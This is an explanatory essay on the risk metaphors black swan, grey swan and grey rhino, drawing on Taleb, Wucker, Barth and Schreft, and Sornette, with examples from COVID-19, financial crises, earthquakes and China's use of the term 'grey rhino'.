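# Black swans and grey rhinos: were catastrophic surprises foreseeable, and would an AI crisis be?

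## What do black swan, white swan, grey swan and grey rhino mean?

"Black swan" and "grey rhino" are metaphors for catastrophes that catch people unprepared. Nassim Nicholas Taleb, an essayist and former options trader, popularized "black swan" in his 2007 book *The Black Swan*, where it means an extreme event that lay outside people's expectations. Michele Wucker, a policy strategist, coined "grey rhino" for a danger that is large, likely and in plain view, but neglected. People now use both terms after almost any disaster, usually to argue about whether somebody should have foreseen it.

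COVID-19 set off the best-known argument of this sort. In February 2020 Stephen Moore, an informal economic adviser to President Trump, said the White House saw the outbreak as "one of those classic black swan events", according to Hot Air's *Trump faces "black swan" threat to the economy and reelection* (2020). On 5 March the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital warned the chief executives of its companies about "the black swan of 2020" and told them to question their assumptions about cash, staffing and sales, according to Axios' *Sequoia Capital calls coronavirus "the black swan of 2020"* (2020). Two weeks later Trump said nobody had ever seen anything like it. In *Foreseeable Unforeseeables* (2020), the economist Jeffrey Frankel answered with two precedents, an Ebola outbreak that had killed 11,000 people in West Africa a few years earlier and the influenza of 1918-19, which killed 675,000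 Americans.

Taleb, who coined the term, objected too. "It was not a black swan. It was a white swan," he told Bloomberg on 30 March, adding that companies and governments had no excuse for being unprepared (Mothership, *Black Swan author Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pandemic not Black Swan event*, 2020). In the same interview, he attacked the $2 trillion American relief package as a bailout for investors and for companies that had run down their cash to buy back stock (PanARMENIAN.Net, *Nassim Taleb says Covid-19 pandemic is not a "black swan"*, 2020). Wucker had already complained in *No, the coronavirus pandemic wasn't an 'unforeseen problem'* (2020) that the readiness to see crises as black swans gave policymakers an excuse for failing to act. The dispute over the word was therefore partly about blame. It was also confused, because the people using these words in 2020 did not all mean the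 same things by them.

### The bird

The image of the black swan comes from the Roman poet Juvenal, who called a good wife a rare bird, very like a black swan (quoted in context by the South China Morning Post). The joke worked because his readers believed that black swans did not exist. Low (2016) writes in *Black swan* that Europeans went on believing this for some 1,500 years and used the bird as a symbol of the impossible, much as people use flying pigs now. In 1697 the Dutch navigator Willem de Vlamingh found black swans in Western Australia.

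In 1843, the philosopher John Stuart Mill used "all swans are white" to show how a long run of consistent observations can lead to a false generalisation. Karl Popper later used the same example to argue that observation can refute a scientific theory but never prove it. Taleb borrows the example but leaves most of this argument behind. In a footnote to his prologue, *On the Plumage of Birds*, he separates the logical question of whether an exception is possible from his own question of how much exceptional events matter. The sighting of a black swan surprised a few ornithologists but caused no harm.

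### Taleb's three attributes

Taleb (2007), in *Prologue to The Black Swan*, defines a black swan as an event with three attributes. It is an outlier, outside all of a given observer's expectations, because "nothing in the past can convincingly point to its possibility". It has an extreme impact. After it happens, people make up explanations that make it seem predictable.

Whether an event is a black swan depends on the observer, though most people who used the term in 2020 left that out. Taleb calls the search for an "objective Black Swan", the same for everyone, the most severe mistake readers make with his idea. His example is the attacks of 11 September 2001, which were a black swan for the victims but not for the men who planned them.

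The second attribute does not require the impact to be bad. Taleb's examples include the spread of the internet, and he advises people to expose themselves to good black swans while making themselves robust to bad ones. He also counts it as a black swan when a highly expected event does not happen.

Taleb's third attribute, that people explain the event after the fact, doesn't distinguish black swans from foreseeable disasters, because people explain those afterwards too, and with more justification. Somebody who insists after a disaster that it was obviously coming may be right, or may be showing hindsight bias, the tendency to think an outcome was more predictable than it was once it is known. Identifying a black swan therefore depends almost entirely on the first attribute, which Taleb applies generously. He writes that "just about everything of significance around you might qualify".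 The Conversation's *Coronavirus is significant, but is it a true black swan event?* objects that if next to everything is a black swan, then nothing is.

### White swan, grey swan, grey rhino

Taleb uses "white swan" to mean a high-impact event that was sure to happen eventually, even if nobody knew when, and he applied the term to the Covid-19 pandemic. In *Black Swans and Financial Stability*, the economists Barth and Schreft (2025) note his usage but define the term differently, as an infrequent, damaging event that experts understand well enough to estimate its likelihood. Their examples include the Fukushima nuclear disaster and the influenza pandemic of 2009. An event can meet either definition without meeting the other.

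"Grey swan" has no agreed definition. Taleb put the phrase in the title of the third part of *The Black Swan*, and other writers have since used it in different ways. Investor Daily's *Coronavirus is no black swan* defines grey swans as things that might happen but probably won't. Mothership argues that anyone who can write an event down in advance has conceived of it, so it can be at most a grey swan. Two writers cited by Barth and Schreft called COVID-19 a grey swan, meaning an unprecedented event that was highly unlikely but conceivable. Barth and Schreft themselves define a grey swan as a damaging event that people know is possible but to which they cannot attach a probability. The common core is a rare, high-impact event that is known to be possible and hard to put a probability on.

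A grey rhino is a highly probable, high-impact threat that is visible but neglected. Wucker introduced the term at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2013 and published a book on it in 2016, and her definition has stayed fairly stable. In an interview with Siddiqi (2019), *The Very Obviousness of a Problem Makes Us Vulnerable to Ignoring It*, she described it as the "obvious, probable danger that gets neglected, downplayed, or outright ignored". According to the publisher's summary of her book, *The Gray Rhino*, such threats arrive after a series of warnings and visible evidence. Wucker also distinguishes the grey rhino from the elephant in the room. In Carnegie Council's *When the Gray Rhino Hits Asia* (2017), she explained that the elephant just stands there and nobody does anything about it, whereas the rhino is charging, and she wants the people in its path to recognise that they have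 a choice.

### Risk, uncertainty and the unknown unknown

Much of the confusion about black, white and grey swans comes from treating different kinds of ignorance as the same. The economist Frank Knight distinguished two kinds in *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit* (1921), using "risk" for cases where people know or can measure the probabilities and "uncertainty" for cases where they can't.

An urn of 90 balls illustrates the difference between risk and uncertainty. Thirty balls are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in a proportion the player doesn't know. The player can work out a fair price for a bet on red because the probability of drawing red is one third, so that bet involves risk. A bet on yellow involves uncertainty, because the player knows only that the probability is between zero and two thirds.

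In both bets the player has a full list of what might come out of the urn. An unknown unknown is a possibility missing from that list, such as a wasp that stings the player's hand. Donald Rumsfeld, the former US defence secretary, made the phrase famous, but writers on aviation had already applied it to surprises such as the metal fatigue that destroyed Comet airliners in the 1950s. Kay (2020), in *Coronavirus*, treats unknown unknowns as the opposite extreme from true randomness and reads Taleb's black swan as a metaphor for those that occur in business and finance.

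Barth and Schreft classify damaging events by these three states. White swans have known probabilities, grey swans have unknown probabilities, and black swans are events that nobody had imagined. Events with small or local effects are ducks. The classification is meant to remove an ambiguity in Taleb's account, which describes a black swan as both rare and unpredictable. They point out that to call something rare, one must already know about it and have some idea of how often it happens. The term "100-year storm", for example, assumes that somebody understands the distribution of storms. An event that nobody has imagined can't be called improbable in that sense, because nobody has assigned it a probability. Better forecasts and insurance help with rare events, but Barth and Schreft recommend resilience against unimagined ones, meaning the ability to survive a shock without having predicted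 it.

In their scheme, an event can also change colour as people learn. The first pandemic in history was a black swan, but every later one belongs to a class of events that people know is possible. SARS in 2003 was a grey swan, and the 2009 influenza was a white one. Yet they class COVID-19 as a black swan, the reverse of Taleb's verdict. Their definition permits this because it includes events that someone had contemplated, if people had badly misunderstood what the event would mean. A definition this broad brings back some of the vagueness that they set out to remove.

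### Four questions, not one scale

The four labels classify events by different criteria, so they don't form a single scale from unforeseeable to obvious, although their colours suggest one.

| Label | Had the observer imagined it? | How probable was it? | How large is the impact? | Did anyone act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black swan (Taleb) | No | The observer had no basis for a figure | Extreme, for good or ill | Not part of the definition |
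| White swan (Taleb) | Yes | Sure to come eventually, date unknown | Great | Not part of the definition |
| Grey swan (Barth and Schreft) | Yes | Unknown | High or extreme | Not part of the definition |
| Grey rhino (Wucker) | Yes, it was visible | High | High | No, or far too little |

Only the grey rhino has a substantive entry in the last column. Wucker sometimes contrasts it with Taleb's black swan on probability alone, and the two do differ in probability, but a probable threat is a grey rhino only if people are also neglecting it. If two cities sit on the same geological fault, and one has reinforced its buildings while the other has put this off for decades, the coming earthquake is a white swan for both but a grey rhino only for the second. Once the second city reinforces its buildings, the earthquake is no longer a grey rhino, although it is just as likely as before.

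One event can be both a black swan and a grey rhino, because the first label depends on the observer and the second on what people did. Taleb lists the collapse of the Soviet bloc among events that an observer could not have guessed beforehand, while the summary of Wucker's book lists the fall of the Soviet Union among those that were evident well in advance. One of them may be wrong, or both may be right about different people, if some saw the decay and ignored it while others never suspected it. Wucker herself allows for such overlap, saying that behind nearly every black swan is a "crash" (herd) of grey rhinos.

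Taleb and Wucker disagree about whether foreseeing a disaster is enough to limit its harm. Taleb writes that the 2004 Indian Ocean tsunami would not have done the damage it did had people expected it, because fewer would have lived on those coasts and someone would have installed a warning system. He concludes, "What you know cannot really hurt you." That holds only if people act on their expectations, and Wucker's subject is the cases in which they do not.

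### Kinds of event and particular events

For all four labels, foreseeing a kind of event is different from foreseeing a particular event. Someone foresees a kind of event if they know that one will or may well happen. To foresee a particular event, they must also know roughly when it will happen and what its effects will be. Seismologists, for example, can say that a known fault will produce another large earthquake, but not on which day.

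An event can be improbable in any one year and still be likely over a longer period. Suppose a fault has a 1 per cent chance of a large earthquake each year, independently of other years. The chance of at least one in the next century is 1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 63 per cent, and over three centuries it is about 95 per cent. The earthquake is improbable over the year that a budget covers but close to certain over the centuries that a city may last, so any estimate of its probability has to state the period. Frankel makes much the same point about pandemics in *Black Swans Like COVID-19 are Predictable*, saying that one was likely eventually, though nobody could have predicted it for a given year.

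Whether a catastrophe has a precedent depends as much on how specifically it is described as on the period. Almost any catastrophe has one if described broadly enough, but none does once the description includes enough detail about cause, date and toll. Terrorists had bombed the World Trade Center in 1993, so a second attack on it was a familiar kind of event, but flying hijacked airliners into the towers was not. Taleb can therefore call 11 September a black swan without contradicting a critic who says an attack on an obvious target was foreseeable.

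How detailed a forecast needs to be depends on what someone would have to do in response. An official deciding whether to evacuate a city needs to know roughly what day an earthquake will strike, while an engineer writing the building code only needs to know that the fault is active and about how strong the shaking could be.

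## Why does Taleb hold that some catastrophes cannot be forecast?

Taleb argues that an observer can study the past carefully and still get the future wrong. His example, in *The Fourth Quadrant* (Taleb, 2008), is a turkey that people feed every day for 1,000 days. Each meal adds to the statistical evidence that humans care about its welfare. On day 1,001 the butcher kills it. Bertrand Russell told much the same story in 1912 about a chicken.

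The turkey's confidence can be calculated with the rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out in the eighteenth century for an observer who knows nothing about a process except its record. If something has happened s times in n trials, the chance of it happening in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2). After 1,000 meals in 1,000 days, the chance of another meal is 1,001/1,002, or about 99.9 per cent. The figure rises with every meal, so the turkey is most confident just before its death.

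The rule is less naive than it looks, because it gives the turkey only about a one-half chance (1,001/2,001) of another 1,000 days without a missed meal. But it assigns almost the same risk to each day ahead, so the turkey has no reason to fear one day more than another.

Laplace's rule assumes that the trials are independent and that the chance of a meal is the same each day. The turkey's days don't meet these conditions, because the butcher feeds the bird in order to kill it. Each meal that raised the turkey's confidence also brought the slaughter closer. To foresee the slaughter, the turkey needed to know why butchers feed turkeys, and a longer record of meals would only have made it more confident.

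Taleb had bankers in mind. Someone had sold a friend of his a package of subprime loans by arguing that 30 years of history showed the trade was safe. Barth and Schreft describe a similar error at the insurer AIG, which sold protection against losses on mortgage securities, assuming that house prices could not fall in many American states at once. Because AIG thought the risk was small, it sold a lot of protection and lost more than it would have if it had made no estimate and stayed out of the market.

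The butcher was not surprised, and neither were the men who planned the attacks of 11 September 2001. A black swan is relative to an observer, so the fact that an event was a black swan for the turkey doesn't show that nobody could have foreseen it. That would require showing that nobody understood the cause, or that those who did would never have told anyone.

Often somebody does understand the danger beforehand. The physicist Didier Sornette and his colleague Dmitry Chernov examined more than 500 industrial, environmental and technological disasters, and Sornette (2025), in *Mastering Uncertainty*, reports that people inside the organisations had suppressed signs of danger. Before the space shuttle Challenger exploded in 1986, engineers had data showing that damage to its O-ring seals increased sharply in the cold, but managers launched it at 2°C. The explosion was hardly a black swan for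 those engineers, though it may have been one for the television audience.

### Thin tails and fat tails

The turkey could have avoided its error by learning about the butcher. Taleb's other main argument is about how large an event will be, so it applies even to observers who know what kind of event to expect.

Taleb distinguishes domains where no single observation matters much, which he calls Mediocristan, from domains where one observation can dominate the total, which he calls Extremistan. If the heaviest person on the planet joins a group of 1,000 people, the group's total weight barely changes, but if Bill Gates joins, his fortune far exceeds everyone else's combined. *Learning to Expect the Unexpected* (Taleb, 2004) traces the difference to physical limits. Nobody can be 200 miles tall, but nothing physical stops a price from rising a billionfold, as happened during Germany's hyperinflation.

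Statisticians describe the difference by how quickly probability falls as events get larger. A normal distribution, the bell curve that roughly fits human height, has a thin tail, meaning that probability falls extremely fast. The chance of exceeding the average by more than 4 standard deviations is about 1 in 32,000. For 8 standard deviations it is about 1 in 1.6 quadrillion, so doubling the threshold makes the event some 50 billion times rarer.

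Under a power law, which has a fat tail, the chance that an event exceeds size x is (m/x)^α, where m is the size of the smallest event counted and α sets how fast the tail thins out. If α is 1.5, doubling the threshold multiplies the probability by 2^(−1.5), or about 0.35, whatever the starting threshold. About 35 per cent of disasters that kill at least 1,000 people would therefore kill at least 2,000, and about 35 per cent of those that kill at least a million would kill at least two million.

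One result is that extreme events have no typical size. Taleb contrasts this with life expectancy, where the expected remainder shrinks with age. A woman of 79 in a developed country can expect to live about 10 more years, and a woman of 90 about 4.7. With a fat tail, the expected remainder grows as the event gets larger. Taleb estimates that a war known to have killed more than 5 million people should be expected to kill about 10 million, and one known to have killed more than 500 million, a billion. He says many people predicted the First World War but nobody predicted its magnitude. In the terms of the previous section, they foresaw the kind of event but not the most important features of this particular one.

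Fat tails also make past averages misleading. Under a power law with exponent α greater than 1, the largest fraction p of events accounts for a share p^(1 − 1/α) of the long-run total. The worst disaster in every thousand therefore causes 10 per cent of all the damage if α is 1.5, and 53 per cent if α is 1.1. A record of 100 disasters has about a nine in ten chance of containing no disaster that bad. The average of such a record will tend to underestimate the expected damage, by about a tenth if α is 1.5 and by more than half if it is 1.1.

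An analyst who knew the exponent could correct for this, but the exponent must be estimated from the same short record. Taleb computed it more than 40,000 times from samples of economic data and found a mean error of more than 1, enough to confuse an exponent of 2 with one of 3. Changing the exponent by less than that error multiplied the expected loss beyond a given threshold by more than ten. The frequency of rare events is just as hard to estimate. By Taleb's rough estimate, it takes about 3,000 days of data to establish that an event happens once in 1,000 days, and 15,000 or more for one that happens once in 5,000.

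Estimates of very rare events therefore rest mostly on theory. In August 2007, a financial economist told the *Wall Street Journal* that markets had just seen events that "would happen once in 10,000 years". Taleb pointed out that the man had not lived long enough to know this from experience. The figure could only have come from a model, and the events were stronger evidence that the model was wrong than that such events are rare.

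### The fourth quadrant

Taleb accepts that statistics is useful for some decisions. He sorts decisions by whether the tail of the probability distribution is thin or fat, and by whether the decision-maker cares only whether something happens or also how large it is. A bet on who wins a football match is binary because only the result matters, but an insurer covering earthquakes also needs to know how much it will have to pay.

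| | Thin tail | Fat tail |
|---|---|---|
| **Only the occurrence matters** | First quadrant: statistics works very well | Second quadrant: manageable, but few real decisions are this simple |
| **The size matters too** | Third quadrant: statistics works surprisingly well | Fourth quadrant: statistical estimates are unreliable |

Taleb is pessimistic about forecasting only in the fourth quadrant, where the outcome depends on the size of events and a few extreme ones dominate the total. He gives the example of a portfolio of derivatives exposed to British interest rates between 1988 and 2008. Nearly 99 per cent of its variation over those 20 years came from a single day, when the European Monetary System collapsed, so a risk manager with excellent data on all the other days would have known almost nothing about the portfolio.

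Limiting possible losses, which Taleb calls clipping the tail, can move a decision out of the fourth quadrant without any improvement in forecasting. An insurer that caps its total payout still doesn't know how bad the next earthquake will be, but it knows the most it can lose. Taleb also puts any domain whose distribution he doesn't know into Extremistan, so his caution extends beyond the domains where there is evidence of fat tails. That may be a sensible rule for decisions, but it doesn't show that those domains have fat tails.

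### How surprise adds to the harm

Taleb argues that some catastrophes happen because nobody expects them. He asks the reader to imagine a legislator who pushes through a law requiring locked, bulletproof cockpit doors on every airliner, in force from 10 September 2001. The law would have prevented the next day's attacks, but the legislator would have got no credit, because nobody would have known what the doors had prevented. Airlines would have complained about the cost and pilots about the inconvenience, and voters might well have removed the legislator from office.

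One point of the example is that opponents adapt. Terrorists look for an attack that nobody has guarded against, so defending against the expected attack may only move the danger elsewhere. Taleb concedes that "something else might have taken place". He applies the same reasoning to business, where a competitor will already have used any restaurant idea that everyone can foresee. The reasoning doesn't apply to earthquakes or viruses, which don't deliberately evade forecasts. Surprise doesn't cause these disasters, but it can make their effects worse, as when the 2004 tsunami hit coasts that had received no warning.

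A warning that people act on can look afterwards like a false alarm, so the record of disasters understates how often somebody foresaw one. This is in tension with the claim that such events cannot be foreseen. Taleb's imagined legislator, who requires locked cockpit doors before 11 September 2001, also didn't need to predict the attack to justify the locks. Hijacking had been a familiar crime for decades, and a lock works against a hijacker whatever he plans to do with the aircraft.

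### Robustness instead of prediction

Taleb concludes that people should put less effort into predicting extreme events and more into being able to survive them. In his words, the problem is easier "if we focus on robustness to errors rather than improving predictions".

Survival depends on how exposed one is to a shock. A bank whose assets are worth 30 times its capital is bankrupt if they fall by a little over 3 per cent, so its risk model has to be almost exactly right. An investor with no debts can be badly wrong and recover. Taleb therefore recommends redundancy, such as spare cash and spare capacity, and warns against optimisation, which removes both. On one day in August 2007, Goldman Sachs had 24 times its average daily volume of transactions. Taleb asks whether 29 times would have brought the system down, which nobody could have worked out from past volumes.

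Students and practitioners often asked Taleb whether he had a better model. He replied that knowing where the models fail is itself useful. He also said that his advice was about what to avoid, and that people can refuse to drink water without evidence that it is poisonous.

Robustness still requires some foresight. Whoever builds a sea wall must have some idea of how high the water could come. Cash reserves help in many sorts of crisis, but they don't stop a virus. Anyone who wants to be robust therefore has to imagine broad kinds of shock and decide how much protection to buy. Taleb acknowledges that this redundancy costs money, and compares it to the price of an option. But robustness reduces the need to know the date and exact form of the shock.

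### Can an event be both rare and unpredictable?

Barth and Schreft object that "rare" presupposes a known distribution, while "unpredictable" implies that there is none. Taleb's prologue partly answers this by describing black swans as improbable according to our current knowledge, which makes rarity a feature of the observer's model. The turkey's model made slaughter a 1-in-1,002 event, and the model was wrong. An event can therefore be rare according to a model that could not predict it. Barth and Schreft come close to granting this when they write that a black swan may only have seemed rare given existing models.

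Their objection does show that Taleb uses one name for two arguments, which support different conclusions about what an observer could have known. The turkey never imagined the slaughter, whereas an insurer facing a fat tail has imagined an earthquake but can't say how large it will be. Most people would call the earthquake a grey swan.

Barth and Schreft's scheme of swans and ducks separates prior awareness of an event from its magnitude, plotting one against the other in a grid. They judge awareness by how well existing models of the world hold up after the event.

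| Magnitude | Known known: models still fit | Known unknown: models need major recalibration | Unknown unknown: models are missing or badly wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme or high | White swan | Grey swan | Black swan |
| Moderate or low | Duck | Duck | Duck |

The grid classifies some events differently from Taleb. His prologue includes the 1987 stock market crash among its examples of black swan dynamics, but Barth and Schreft class it as a grey swan. They also want to define black swans by "common wisdom" rather than by the perspective of a particular observer.

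This replaces many observers with one collective observer, but somebody still has to decide whose views that observer holds. They count the dropping of the atomic bomb as a black swan, although the scientists and officials who built it had been working towards that for years. The grid is also of little use in advance, because nobody can tell how badly a model will fail until it has failed.

They offer a better reason for thinking that no one can foresee certain crises. People can learn how a complex system works if its rules stay fixed, as physicists did with quantum mechanics, and they can keep up with a changing system if it is simple. The financial system is complex and also adapts, so what people learn about it goes out of date as they learn it. The turkey was surprised because it overlooked the butcher, but this difficulty arises even when nobody has overlooked a knowable cause.

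### Dragon kings

Unlike Taleb, Sornette argues that many extreme events can be predicted. If a single power law describes both small and large earthquakes, then a great earthquake is a small one that didn't stop growing, and nothing at the outset shows that it will be dangerous. *Prediction* (2010) attributes this view to the black swan theory and presents the "dragon king" as its refutation.

A dragon king is an event too large to fit the power law that describes smaller events of the same kind. Sornette (2009), in *Dragon-Kings, Black Swans and the Prediction of Crises*, reports such outliers in six kinds of data, including city sizes, falls in financial markets and the energies of epileptic seizures. He attributes them to special mechanisms, often a feedback that drives a system towards a tipping point. A system close to a tipping point may recover more slowly from small shocks and fluctuate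 more widely, which could serve as a warning. Sornette compares the forecaster to a doctor who can't say when a patient will fall ill but recognises the risk factors.

The claim is most precise for financial bubbles. As investors copy one another, the price P is supposed to follow the formula

ln P(t) = A + B(t_c − t)^β [1 + C cos(ω ln(t_c − t) + φ)]

where t_c is the critical time at which the bubble is most likely to end. With B negative and β between 0 and 1, the price climbs ever more steeply as t_c approaches, and the cosine adds swings that come closer and closer together. An analyst fits the curve to prices so far and reads off t_c.

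Sornette, Woodard and colleagues (2009), in *The Financial Bubble Experiment*, tested the method in a way that hindsight could not distort. Beginning in November 2009, they wrote down forecasts for four assets, kept them secret, and published a digital fingerprint of each document so that nobody could alter it later. They opened the forecasts in May 2010 and counted two as successes, those for Brazil's stock index and gold, which both stopped rising rapidly within the forecast period. A bond index's bubble had ended a month or two before they published. Cotton fell by 12 per cent in the forecast period and then recovered, and they judged that its bubble was still growing.

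Two successes in four is weak support, and counting these two as successes is generous. The group had not defined success in advance. Its wider window for gold, intended to have a 90 per cent chance of containing the end of the bubble, was almost 11 months long. Brazil's index stopped climbing on time, but its largest fall, of 11 per cent, came about two weeks after the window closed. None of these was a catastrophe. The group explained that great crashes happen once or twice a decade at most, so testing forecasts of them would take too long for an academic career. Taleb makes the same complaint about rare events in general, and it applies equally to dragon kings.

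An independent test also gave mixed results. *Testing for financial crashes using the Log Periodic Power Law model* (2010) fitted the formula to the run-up to 11 crashes in Hong Kong's Hang Seng index between 1970 and 2008. The fitted values fell within the ranges that Sornette and a colleague had called typical of bubbles in only seven cases. The fit could have predicted the large fall of 2008, but the data did not support the mechanism proposed to explain the formula. The study also did not count how often the same pattern appears without a crash, and without that count the pattern is of little use as a warning.

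Earthquakes show another gap in the theory, because an event can qualify as a dragon king without giving a warning that people can use. Li and Sornette (2025), in *Haicheng and Tangshan Earthquakes as Potential Dragon-Kings*, tested two Chinese earthquakes against the usual distribution for their regions and found that both were outliers. Using only the earthquakes before each main shock, they put the probability of such an outlier occurring by chance at between 0.3 and 1 per cent for Haicheng in 1975, and at a few per cent for Tangshan in 1976. They urge caution because they had so few earlier earthquakes to compare. A dense swarm of foreshocks preceded the Haicheng earthquake, and officials evacuated the city. Tangshan had no authoritative warning, and the earthquake killed nearly 240,000 people. The statistical test also needs the size of the main shock, so nobody can run it until the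 earthquake has happened.

Taleb has a partial reply to the statistical side of the argument. He has said that if the true distribution were not a power law, his argument would stay the same and only take longer to phrase. He uses power laws as a tool for reasoning about extremes whose origin he doesn't understand, so finding outliers beyond the power law doesn't refute him, though a long record of successful warnings about such outliers would.

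### Could evidence refute the theory?

Evidence could refute parts of Taleb's theory. He claims, based on 40 years of economic data, that past extreme losses do not predict later ones and that estimates of fat tails are too unstable to use. Other researchers can check both claims and look for domains in which forecasts of extreme events succeed. Meteorologists, for instance, track hurricanes for days before landfall, relying more on the physics of the storm than on the frequency of past storms.

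The general thesis that black swans occur is harder to test. Santoli and Siebenbrunner (2018), in *An ontological investigation of unimaginable events*, offer a proof of it. They assume that an event occurs that is so bad that the observer can imagine nothing worse, and that for every event that occurs, a worse one occurs. It follows that an event occurs that the observer cannot imagine. The logic is valid, but the assumptions already contain nearly all of the conclusion, and the second requires an endless series of ever worse events, which no finite history could confirm.

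Taleb's judgements about which events are black swans are the least testable part of his account, because the label depends on what an observer expected and he seldom names the observer beforehand. His 2007 prologue lists epidemics, along with fads, fashions and ideas, among the things that follow "Black Swan dynamics". In 2020 he called a pandemic a white swan. The two statements are compatible if the "dynamics" are those of a fat tail, so that another pandemic is certain but its size cannot be predicted. But Taleb introduced the list as examples of events that an observer could not have guessed, and nobody reading it in 2007 could have told whether he would call the next pandemic a black swan or a white one.

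## What does the grey rhino explain, and how well has it been tested?

Taleb is mainly interested in catastrophes that people fail to expect. Wucker asks why, when people do expect one, only some of them act.

Her question came from two debt crises. Early in 2001, as a financial journalist, she wrote about a proposal for Argentina's creditors to give up about 30 per cent of what the country owed them. Bankers called to tell her that everyone thought this was necessary, but that they would lose their jobs if they said so publicly. Their banks were earning fees from restructurings that added to the debt. About nine months later Argentina defaulted, and the creditors lost more than 70 per cent. Wucker told this story in Carnegie Council's *Move Over, Black Swan* (2016), a talk about her book.

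Ten years later, Wucker saw much the same situation in Greece. She told Kalb (2016), in *Q&A with Michele Wucker*, that debt was again rising while output and reserves fell. This time traders, bankers and the financial press discussed the danger openly, and early in 2012 private creditors agreed to a large write-down.

The comparison suggests that people act sooner when they can talk about a danger without risking their jobs. But it rests on two cases that differed in other ways. A Greek collapse would have threatened the euro, so other European governments had strong reasons to arrange a deal. The deal also didn't end the Greek crisis, which worsened again in 2015.

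### Five stages of response

*Meet the Gray Rhino*, the opening chapter of Wucker's book, describes five stages in the usual response to a visible threat: denial, muddling, diagnosis, panic and action. She borrowed the format from the psychiatrist Elisabeth Kübler-Ross, whose five stages of grief also begin with denial.

People in denial don't accept that the threat is real, and they prefer information that is pleasant or confirms their beliefs. Groups make this worse because members would rather go along with a mistaken group than be right alone. A little uncertainty also helps sustain denial. In January 2005 the US Federal Emergency Management Agency gave Louisiana officials a 113-page plan based on a simulated hurricane, which predicted thousands of deaths. Hurricane Katrina, which closely resembled the simulation, reached New Orleans that August. Wucker writes that the city responded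 late and ignored nearly all the plan's recommendations. She suggests that officials stayed in denial because they didn't know when a storm would come or how big it would be. Most residents did leave before the storm arrived, so the neglect wasn't total.

In the muddling stage, people admit the threat exists but put off dealing with it. The main obstacles are institutional. Prevention costs money in this year's budget, while the savings come later and are hard to show in accounts. Wucker accepts that delay is sometimes wise, citing research on economic reform in Latin America and Eastern Europe which suggested that countries did better if they moved slowly and established the rule of law first.

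Diagnosis means working out what to do, and it can become another way to delay. It is slow when the people involved define the problem differently, or when so many share the blame that each can point to someone else.

By the panic stage, the threat is close enough to make people act, but they have little time to think and fewer options left. Wucker's example is President Herbert Hoover, who responded to the Great Depression with the wrong measures. Action is the last stage, and it often comes after the damage. The Netherlands started building defences against the kind of storm expected once in 10,000 years only after a North Sea flood killed nearly 2,000 people there in 1953.

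Wucker sees a paradox across all five stages. Few people will pay to deal with a threat while it is distant and the cost is low. Once it is close, they will pay almost anything, but by then the cost is enormous.

The stages are more convincing as a list of obstacles than as a sequence. Wucker's own first example doesn't follow the order, because a company's board denied a danger and protected itself against it at the same time. In 2001 Glenn Labhart, the chief risk officer of the energy company Dynegy, warned its board that the accounts of Enron, which Dynegy planned to buy, did not add up. The board kept pursuing the deal, but because of his warning it also demanded collateral, and Enron put up its most profitable pipeline. Dynegy took over the pipeline after Enron collapsed.

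Mats Larsson, who reviewed Wucker's book for a website on investment books in 2018, liked the topic and agreed with her solutions. But he objected that she never argued properly for the framework, and that the later chapters contain many case examples but few new general ideas.

### Types of rhino, and what to do about them

Wucker sorted grey rhinos into four types in an interview, *Do "Gray Rhinos" Pose a Greater Threat Than Black Swans?* (Jaye, 2017). A charging rhino needs attention at once, as Hurricane Katrina did in its last days over the Gulf of Mexico. Recurring rhinos have come before, so people have some idea of how to respond. Her examples were financial crises and seasonal influenza, for which health authorities try to predict the main strain each year. A meta-rhino is a structural weakness that makes other threats harder to handle, such as a company board whose members all went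 to the same schools and think alike. An unidentified rhino is a threat whose nature is still unclear, and her example was artificial intelligence.

The last type fits badly with the rest of the theory because Wucker defines a grey rhino as an obvious danger, and it is hard to accuse anyone of ignoring a danger that nobody can yet identify.

Her advice begins with a regular "reality check", in which people ask what large threat they are neglecting, what the consequences will be, and whether they can change anything. She recommends consulting people who will say unwelcome things. She advises anyone facing several threats to consider how fast each is approaching, how much harm it could do, and whether dealing with one would reduce the others. For organisations, she recommends warning systems that trigger a response automatically, under rules agreed while everyone was calm, so that leaders in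 denial can't block it. Larsson thought this wise but doubted that people could easily use past experience to build such systems for future events.

There is little evidence on whether the advice works. In a 2017 interview with the Carnegie Council, Wucker said that a London company had used her framework to prepare for the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union and was not surprised by the result. She didn't say how much the preparation saved, or how similar companies managed without it.

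### The term's career in China

In *Gray rhinos and risk awareness in China and the U.S*, Wucker told Goldkorn that the Chinese edition of the book appeared early in 2017 and was in its third printing within three weeks. On 17 July the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, told regulators in a front-page editorial to guard against both black swans and grey rhinos. The editorial listed risks in credit, shadow banking (lending outside the regular banking system), insurance, the stock market and property. The Shenzhen index of small companies fell 4.3 per cent that day, and the ChiNext index of technology companies fell 5.1 per cent, according to CNNMoney (2017).

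The newspaper's authority explains the fall in prices better than the metaphor does. China's leaders had signalled a tougher line on bubbles at a financial conference the week before. Investors largely knew about the dangers already, but they took the editorial as a sign that officials were about to crack down on speculation with borrowed money.

Readers disagreed about what the rhinos were. Goldkorn's *China to tame 'gray rhinos'* (2017) reported that many took the term to mean four heavily indebted conglomerates, Wanda, Anbang, Fosun and HNA, although the editorial named no companies. Wucker later said that Chinese reporters had never asked her about the four companies. According to SAIF's *Identifying 'gray rhinos' key to reducing their risk* (2017), the party's top economic policy office instead listed shadow banking, the property bubble, the debts of state-owned enterprises, local government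 debt and illegal fundraising.

Ten days after the editorial, the office's deputy head said that the government would not change its policy of reducing debt, according to Xinhua's *No change in China's deleveraging course* (2017). The policy predated the book's Chinese edition. The research firm Rhodium Group dates it to 2016 and finds that it halved credit growth by restraining shadow banking. So officials were using the grey rhino as a name for something they were already doing, though the term may have helped them explain it. Xi Jinping later used the term well beyond finance. In a January 2019 speech that covered risks in politics, ideology, technology and society, he told officials to prevent grey rhinos, according to a translation by the Washington think tank CSIS.

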